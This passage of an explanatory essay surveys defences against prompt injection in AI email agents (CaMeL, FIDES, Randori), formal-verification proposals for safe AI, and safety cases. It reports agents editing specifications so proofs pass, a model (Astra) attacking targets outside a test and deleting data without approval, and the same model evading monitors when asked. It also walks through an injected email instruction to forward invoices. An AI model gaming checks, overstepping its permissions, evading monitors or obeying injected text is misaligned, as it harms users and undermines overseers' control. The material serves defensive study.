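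CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. The *privileged* model makes plans and can call tools, such as one that sends mail, but never reads untrusted material. The *quarantined* model reads that material but can't call any tools. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL refines this pattern by having the privileged model write its plan as a program.

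Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a customer the invoice she requests in her latest email. The privileged model sees only this request and a list of tools. It writes a program with four steps:

1. Get the customer's latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model which invoice number the email mentions.
3. Fetch that invoice.
4. Send it to the customer's address in the company's records.

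The assistant reads the email only after the program has been written. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can only return a value where the program expects an invoice number. The program has one sending step, and nothing in the email can add another or change the address.

The email can still influence which invoice the program fetches, for example by leading the quarantined model to return the number of another customer's invoice. CaMeL deals with this by labelling each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from labelled data inherits the labels.

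Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. In this example, it would block the message because the customer isn't allowed to read the other customer's invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that such checks handle unfamiliar attacks better than methods that look for suspicious text, because the checks depend on the context and on where the data came from.

This design lets the assistant answer the customer who asked about her delivery, which a ban on sending anything after opening a stranger's email would prevent. The company's standing instruction to answer such questions serves as the trusted request, and the program sends the reply to the address the question came from.

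The main weakness of CaMeL's guarantees is that nobody has proved them. CaMeL's designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. The system uses a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak, some of them at the boundary between the program that tracks labels and the ordinary software around it.

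### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft design called FIDES. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses a step, receives the result and then chooses the next. The danger is that a result may contain a stranger's instructions.

FIDES labels every result. If a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planning model can have a tool send "email 1" to a colleague without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise it. The planning model can also open the email, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions.

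A text's labels depend on the labels of its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A text that draws on one trusted and one untrusted source is labeled untrusted.

The policy then checks each important action before the agent takes it. It can require that untrusted text had no part in choosing the action, and that everyone who receives a piece of information is allowed to read it. It can also set different rules for different parts of an action. For example, when an agent sends a message, a company might require a trusted recipient but let the body draw on a stranger's email.

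Some tasks depend on what an email says. If an employee asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar whenever somebody requests one, the planning model must act according to whether an email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let the planner act on that answer, because one word is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. A stranger could still get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar, but couldn't use the answer to give the planner other instructions.

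FIDES's guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It controls the information that an agent copies into its actions, but someone who sees which actions the agent takes may still learn a little about the secrets behind them. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because they think noninterference would in practice stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after it had read something secret.

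### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, to measure how much the guarantees reduce an agent's usefulness. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack workplace chat. It also has 36 attacker goals, which testers pursue by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

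| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent without policy checks completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with policy checks. A company that switched to FIDES from an assistant without checks would instead see a drop of about 34 points.

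After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could still open untrusted text.

Much of the drop in task completion came from the model's difficulty with the hidden values. FIDES completed about 61% of tasks even without policy checks, so the checks account for only about 11 of the 34 percentage points lost. The model sometimes confused the names of stored results or opened untrusted data unnecessarily. A stronger model, o1, raised the score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy should prevent if a stranger could have written the file.

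### A verified successor

To address the lack of proof, Garby and colleagues (2026) designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a version of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and also proved that the software that runs the agents follows the language's rules.

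The theorem allows for randomness in the model's answers and doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. Like the recipient property, it doesn't cover runs that never finish, so a stranger might still be able to make the assistant stop before it replies.

The agent built in this language, Randori, also writes a program before it sees any outside data. It tries the program in a simulated world, where it can safely correct its mistakes, before running it on the real data. The program may also contain *endorsements*, explicit decisions to let a particular piece of untrusted data influence a sensitive action. For example, an employee might ask the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send her 50 dollars, which requires somebody to decide to trust the website. A reviewer can see the endorsements in the program.

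Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and ran CaMeL on them too. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and without attacks, the agents completed these shares of 48 runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% |
| Randori, policy checks always on | 75.0% |

The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without checks means little. Its lead over CaMeL with checks is more convincing, and CaMeL did equally badly with a second model. But a competitor measured CaMeL's performance, and in only one of the four settings. The results can't be compared directly with those for FIDES because the underlying models differ. Endorsements explain part of Randori's success, since two other models completed five or six fewer runs out of 48 without them.

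CaMeL's checks seem hardly worthwhile if only the attacks in the test matter. With GPT-5.2, the attacker succeeded in only one of the 240 attacked runs that finished with the checks off, and in none of 231 with them on. Garby and colleagues estimate that planning before reading generally defeats about two-thirds of the banking attacks, because the program for the user's task never contains the action the attacker needs. The checks are meant to stop an attacker who studies the design and targets actions that the program does contain.

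### Training and detection

Other defences against prompt injection include training the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads and using a second model to scan that material for suspicious text. Costa and colleagues tested a related method, which prompts the model at the start to list the tools it needs and removes the rest. With this method, 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent.

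These defences are easier to add to an existing assistant because they don't require anyone to label its data. They can also help against ordinary mistakes. But a low rate of successful attacks on one test measures only how the defence performs against those attacks on that model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026) reports that many defences of this kind failed when attackers adapted to them.

The company could combine the two approaches by using a well-trained model inside a design like FIDES. The model would make fewer mistakes, and the policy would limit the damage from the rest. The guarantee would come from the labels and checks rather than from the training.

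### What the guarantees leave out

None of these designs ensures that an answer is correct. The quarantined model might misread a legitimate email and pick the wrong one of a customer's own invoices, and every label would still be correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the right person. The company could require trusted text in the body of every message, but the assistant could never send anyone a summary of a customer's email. Guarantees about effects on the world, such as whether a customer loses money, would require much more than labels.

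The designs also trust the user, so they wouldn't stop an employee who wants a fraudulent payment request. An honest employee's request can also let an attack through. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs against Randori, and in both the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues consider it a limit of the whole approach, because a label can show where a payment request came from but not whether it is fraudulent.

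A policy can also permit an action that the agent took for a bad reason. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because strangers could have written them. Without reading them, the model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This happened to complete the task and the policy allowed it, but the same reasoning would have led the model to change the password after an ordinary rent payment.

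Finally, somebody has to write the policies and labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also matched the labels to the attacks in advance. The office manager has no list of attacks to work from. She might reasonably mark the company's shared folder as trusted, forgetting that the assistant automatically saves customers' attachments there. Instructions in a stranger's attachment would then reach the planning model with a trusted label, and the checks would let them through.

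## Proposals to guarantee the safety of whole AI systems

If a forged invoice gets past the assistant's checks, a customer loses money later. Ruling out that loss would require a guarantee about what happens in the world after an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees of this kind.

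Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone can guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A long record without accidents is better evidence, but only while conditions stay the same. Even after a self-driving car has covered a million miles without help, other drivers may become more aggressive around it as they get used to it, which would make its record a poor guide. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later helped engineers cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

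### Three parts

A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

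Guarantees for image classifiers and email agents don't need a world model, because they cover only the system's inputs and outputs. A specification that mentions a patient's health requires a world model to predict how each output would affect the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
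|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
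| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 4: a program that keeps generating inputs to make the system fail | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another. A level 1 world model, for example, is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, so even a perfect proof would apply only to the simulator.

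A level 7 specification would fully replace the word "safe", because it would contain everything anyone could mean by it. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on reaching level 7, and they expect narrow or partial solutions to be valuable too.

### A pump with a proven limit

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system control a pump that gives a patient a strong painkiller once an hour. The system chooses each dose from his pulse, movements and complaints, and nobody knows exactly how. Let x be the amount of the drug in his body just after a dose, r the share of it that his body removes in the next hour, and u the next dose. The world model has one equation:

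- Amount after the next dose = (1 − r)x + u

It also assumes that the patient starts with none of the drug in his body, that r stays between 0.2 and 0.4, and that the pump delivers exactly the dose the verifier approved. Under the specification, x must not exceed 50 milligrams.

The verifier can approve any dose up to 10 mg. If the patient's body contains at most 50 mg now, it will contain at most 40 mg in an hour, so another 10 mg can't take it past the limit. The patient starts at zero, so the limit holds after every dose. This is an invariant, like the limit on the number of messages in Lamport's buffer, and it holds regardless of why the AI system chooses a dose.

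The model gives a range for r without specifying how likely each value is, and the proof covers the worst value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. If the patient has a button for requesting more of the drug, the model can allow for every possible pattern of button presses, so nobody has to predict when he will be in pain.

The range itself may be wrong. To allow for this, Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose hospital records suggest that r falls below 0.2 in no more than one hour in 100,000. The limit then holds for three days, or 72 hours, with a probability of at least 99.93%. For a year of treatment, the figure is only 91.6%, so it makes sense to approve a system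 for a limited time and then verify it again, as they also suggest. The final guarantee depends on the estimate of ε from hospital records as well as on the proof.

Now suppose the people who wrote the model forgot about kidney failure, and this patient's body removes only 5% of the drug each hour. If he gets 10 mg every hour, the amount in his body passes 50 mg at the sixth dose and keeps rising towards 200 mg. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false.

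Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. According to the model, the patient should have no more than 24.4 mg in his body after the third dose. With failing kidneys he has about 28.5 mg, so an accurate blood test at that point would leave the staff three hours to stop the pump.

The blood test wouldn't help with a harm that the specification leaves out. If a nurse gives the patient a sleeping pill, its combination with the painkiller may stop his breathing even though the painkiller stays below 50 mg and every blood test matches the model. The system would still meet its specification, because neither the model nor the specification mentions breathing. The hospital can add breathing to both only if somebody thinks of it.

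### Proof as "the only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task. They say that no matter how intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that cheap, reliable machines can check its proofs. People could then use the work of an AI system they didn't trust, as long as their equipment would not operate without a proof.

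*Proof-carrying code* is software that can supply a proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard for hardware that runs only such software. In one scenario they discuss, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the chips in the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. They expect that most programs on such hardware won't be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would instead help discover the algorithms and write the proofs.

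The claim about impossibility is true of mathematics, but for a physical system "provably impossible" means impossible according to the world model. The proof about the pump, for example, doesn't rule out a patient's kidney failing.

"The only path" is also too strong. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have good reason to be confident that it is. They also argue that if no proof of safety exists, hostile AI systems will very probably find the weaknesses. But a system may lack a proof just because nobody has found one yet, and other evidence can justify some confidence in the meantime. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a milder paper that both men co-wrote, accepts that there may be other routes to numerical guarantees and recommends pursuing its own approach alongside testing.

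### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 showed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

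Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson considers a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a new virus and a person's whole body over several years to predict the virus's effects precisely. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also have to measure the body's starting state. A project at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and estimates that filling the gaps in microbiology would take about a thousand years of progress.

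One reader called Dickson's example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could do this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anybody. But the same paper proposes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against that proposal. Checking a list is practical but misses new viruses, which are a large part of what people fear AI will help design.

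Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They allow for uncertainty in the model, and they also argue that the most worrying AI systems are the ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can predict the world that well, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs a model that covers every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to understand only one and may be dangerous even if its plans work only one time in ten.

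Their other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least explicit. This is an advantage, because a kidney specialist who reads that r never falls below 0.2 can object before anyone switches on the pump. But they also suggest that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, there is no way to ensure that the system meets its specification. Doctors have established tolerable doses of many drugs through trials, without simulating cells. Trials produce estimates rather than proofs, but the pump's guarantee also depended on an estimate.

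Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that her synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building systems from simple hardware that reveals tampering, which should help. Dickson expects that guarantees about physical machines will still require continuous inspections, and that leading AI companies probably won't agree to them.

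These objections limit where proof applies. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer, without proving that they never crash. A hospital that can model one drug but not the whole patient still benefits. People who believe verifiable properties can fully replace "safe" can hope that science will eventually supply better models, but until it does, they can't verify much about a new virus.

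### What AI systems can now prove

Proof has also been very laborious. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the work of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-day per line of code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand.

Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones and predicted that AI would make them much easier.

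That prediction has held up well. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (whose tools automate part of the proving), 44% in Rust with the Verus verifier, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures aren't exactly comparable. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

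Tests of this kind mostly involve single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 larger collections of code, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the missing programs and prove every specification, because any they left unproved could leave a bug undetected. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 collections in August 2026, but it didn't prove a single specification on the hardest ones. The agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building the library of shared results they needed.

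Ammann reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. Zlib is a compression library found in virtually every computer. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. They proved that if a user types the command to print "hello world", only that text or one of several listed errors can appear. The proof covers every order in which the computer's eight processors could take their steps, as well as power failures and restarts. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, but a program checks it, so nobody has to read it. Whenever the researchers changed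 the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

The comparison with seL4 isn't exact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use tools and a processor model that other people had built, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They haven't proved, as the seL4 team did, that one program can't learn another's secrets. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy their theorem, so they ran the system to confirm that it prints. Even so, the labour required has fallen from decades to months.

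The objection that verification takes too much work is therefore much weaker for software than it was when Dickson wrote. It was never a reason in principle to reject replacing "safe" entirely with verifiable properties, since a property that takes a lot of work to check can still be checked. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help in time with models and specifications.

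### Mistakes in the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that the gap between a specification and what its user intended is hard to evaluate.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran into this gap. One of their theorems about whether files survive a crash assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of its original disk, so a crash could do no damage. An agent had recorded the problem in a long project document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They discovered the problem only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

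Agents had sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, so the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files the agents should not edit.

Their world model, the official mathematical description of the processor, was also wrong, because it allowed one processor to restore a link to memory that another had deleted. They found the error because a proof failed, which is a reason to attempt proofs. A hospital should expect more mistakes in its model of a patient, because patients, unlike processors, are not designed by engineers who can describe them completely.

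Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their test, but some errors remained. The team found several of them by letting agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program violated it. This method catches specifications that are too strict. It helps less with those that are too weak, because a correct program can satisfy them without any contradiction.

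*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so researchers need ways to consult the user quickly. One way is to ask about concrete cases. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could look for situations in which two proposed specifications give different results. For the pump, an AI system might ask the doctor whether a tenth of a gram of painkiller would be acceptable for a patient whose kidneys had failed. It might also ask about sleeping pills if it knew enough medicine.

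The main difficulty in verifying small programs has largely moved from writing the proof to writing the right specification. Proofs were still a serious obstacle in August 2026, however, for the hardest collections of code that Ye and colleagues tested.

### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that set out to put these ideas into practice. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised statement of aims, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA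 funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams that were to develop numerical guarantees for AI used in these fields.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

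ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the possibility that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had ruled this out. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. This makes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan less likely to succeed, because it depends on manufacturers everywhere refusing to run unproved code.

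By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann promised in the call for these projects that an independent team of attackers would test the results every eight weeks. This is a sensible precaution because a proof may rest on a false assumption. Existing projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the process.

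The tools may eventually help with harder physical problems, such as a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. For the pump, a person can see why the amount never passes 50 mg. People may be unable to write such an argument by hand for the grid, so researchers train a *neural certificate*, a learned mathematical function whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. Checking the function is much easier than finding it. ARIA's *Funded projects* explains that a certificate should show that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. The guarantee would still be no more reliable than the model of the grid.

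ARIA attributes its changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they aren't evidence that guarantees for physical systems have failed. Ammann still plans to move into medical devices, transport and energy as the tools improve. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and most of that work may fall to others. For complex scientific models, such as models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests it may be necessary to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct, which is much weaker than guaranteeing what will happen.

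### Harms without a formula

Cybersecurity is well suited to proof partly because people can often define a break-in. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, although a system that let in a thief with a stolen password would still meet that specification. Other harms are harder to define, even roughly.

Suppose the office manager wants a guarantee that the email assistant never manipulates a customer. She might forbid false statements, but the assistant could still truthfully tell an anxious customer ten times a day that only two items are left. She might instead require that the customer would have made the same choice with full information and time to think. This is closer to what she means, but it concerns a hypothetical choice, and checking it would require a model of the customer's mind. Dalrymple and colleagues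 mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome, but a verifier would then have to predict their judgment.

Proponents of these guarantees acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can replace it with something easier to measure, but a strong AI system may find ways to score well on the measure while doing harm. Developers can also train a neural network to recognise manipulation and use its output in a formal specification. If this network misses one manipulative message in a thousand, an assistant that tries 1,000 independent wordings has about a 63% chance of finding one that gets through. A proof that the assistant sends only messages the network accepts would still be correct, even if the assistant sent that manipulative message.

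A stricter rule can sometimes avoid the problem, as when a company allows only 50 approved replies. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a property may be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can require a car not to hit pedestrians, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph. This works for collisions because the harm is a physical event, but it doesn't help with manipulation, where the harm depends on how a person came to a decision.

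Their final reply is that most approaches to AI safety need formal specifications, or at least a formal statement of what an AI system should optimise, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. That is a fair answer to rivals who also rely on formulas, but it doesn't show that verifiable properties can fully replace the word "safe", because people can judge many harms without a formula. If the manager chose a precise definition of manipulation, she would use her broader idea of harm to correct it as soon as the assistant found a cruel method that it allowed. Herley found that people correct lists of security goals in much the same way.

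This is the strongest objection to full replacement, and better models and easier proofs won't remove it. Partial replacement is still possible. The manager can have a proven limit of one sales message per customer per day, which would spare the anxious customer nine of the ten messages, but someone would still have to read the one that gets sent.

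## Keeping "safe" as the conclusion of a written argument

The office manager has to decide whether to switch the assistant on, and she can't settle that from a list of proven properties alone. Safety engineers have long handled such decisions by keeping "safe" as the conclusion and requiring somebody to write out the argument for it in steps that other people can check. They call this document a *safety case*.

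*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, traces the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It quotes a definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A developer therefore can't write one safety case for everything a model might do. Engineers start writing the safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until they retire the system.

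### The parts of the argument

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this assistant is acceptably safe for answering our customers' email". The *context* fixes what the claim covers, including the version of the system, who uses it and how much work it does. The writer then lists the hazards and divides the top claim into sub-claims, often one for each hazard, and keeps dividing until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

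The argument also includes warrants and defeaters, which make it easier to challenge. A *warrant* states what a step depends on, for example that the listed hazards are the only serious ones. A *defeater* is anything that, if true, would undo a claim.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI agent to write software. The safety case covers harm through the company's product code separately from harm by other routes, and it records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. RobotCorp is deciding at this stage whether to pay for more work, so the case's conclusion is only that the company could justify deployment later, once it has built the planned controls and collected the evidence, and not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

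### A safety case for the email assistant

The manager's top claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering customers' email at her company for the next year. The context would include one version of the model, 20,000 incoming messages a month, and a mail gateway that all the assistant's messages must pass through. A full case would need branches for fraud by employees, cruel replies and much else, but three branches are enough to show the different kinds of support.

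| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| No message carries a document's content to anyone not cleared for it | A proof about the monitor on the mail gateway | A contract filed under the wrong customer; a way of sending that avoids the gateway |
| At most one reply in 1,000 gives a customer false information about her order | 3,000 test replies without a false one | Christmas orders unlike the test messages; a new version of the model |
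| The remaining risk is tolerable | The manager's signed decision and her reasons | A better assistant at the same price; a harm nobody listed |

The first branch uses the clearance property, which a monitor can enforce. Even this branch needs ordinary evidence as well as the proof, because somebody has to inspect the customer files and confirm that the company installed the monitor the proof describes.

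For the second branch, testers would pick 3,000 messages at random from last year's mail, let the assistant answer them, and compare every reply with the warehouse's records. If the testers notice only half of the false replies, finding none supports a limit of one false reply in 500 instead of one in 1,000. The case should therefore include a check on the testers, such as planting some false replies and counting how many they find.

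In the third branch, the manager has to accept or reject the risk that remains after the other two. For example, she could have to decide whether quick answers at midnight are worth having 20 customers a month hear something false about an order. She might compare this with the mistakes her staff make, or ask some customers what they would prefer.

### Why tolerability is not a security property

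Whether a system has a property or a hyperproperty depends only on the runs it can produce. Suppose a flower shop and a divorce lawyer use identical assistants that produce the same runs with the same probabilities. The florist may reasonably tolerate one false reply in 1,000, while the lawyer can't. The two assistants have the same properties and hyperproperties, so being tolerable can't be a property or a hyperproperty.

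Even if the description of a run included more of its surroundings, such as the type of business, someone would still have to judge what limits to set. The contract could allow one false reply in 1,000 for florists and one in 100,000 for lawyers. These limits would be precise, and testers could at least gather evidence about them, but the lawyer could still ask whether 100,000 was the right figure. The manager could also add the rule "nobody switches on the assistant before the manager has signed". A computer could enforce that rule perfectly, but her signature wouldn't establish that she had decided well.

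An engineer could treat whether a risk is tolerable as a question about public opinion, for example by calling a risk tolerable if most well-informed customers would accept it. A survey could then provide evidence, but only about what customers would accept, and deciding that a majority is enough is a judgement about how to treat the minority.

People disagree even about which facts should set the limit. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that standards for general-purpose AI should depend more on what a system can do than on what its owner uses it for. They compare it to a drone built for family photographs that can also carry heavy loads, which they think deserves as much scrutiny as a military drone. By that rule, a powerful model would need strong safeguards even in a flower shop. The rule makes sense for models that criminals could steal or redirect,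 but it would be a poor guide to how many wrong delivery dates a florist should accept.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If the true rate of false replies is p, the chance that n independent replies contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The limit is the rate that solves this equation:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

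The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. If one of the 3,000 replies had been false, the limit would be about 0.16%.

The conditions "independent" and "representative" are hard to meet. Three thousand rewordings of one question about a late parcel amount to little more than one test. Small differences in instructions can also change the results greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. A company that tested only with the more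 explicit instructions would badly underestimate the risk under the less explicit ones.

OpenAI also had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks, with simulated tools, while an automated monitor checked for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 cases as serious, a category that includes deleting data without the user's approval, but none as part of a broader plan against the user's wishes. By the 3/n rule, finding no such plans in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a rate of up to 55 per million. This bound assumes the monitor would have detected them, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers asked it to.

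For failures that could kill many people, even millions of tests would be too few. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993). A common target for aircraft controls is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running at once would still need 34 years, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

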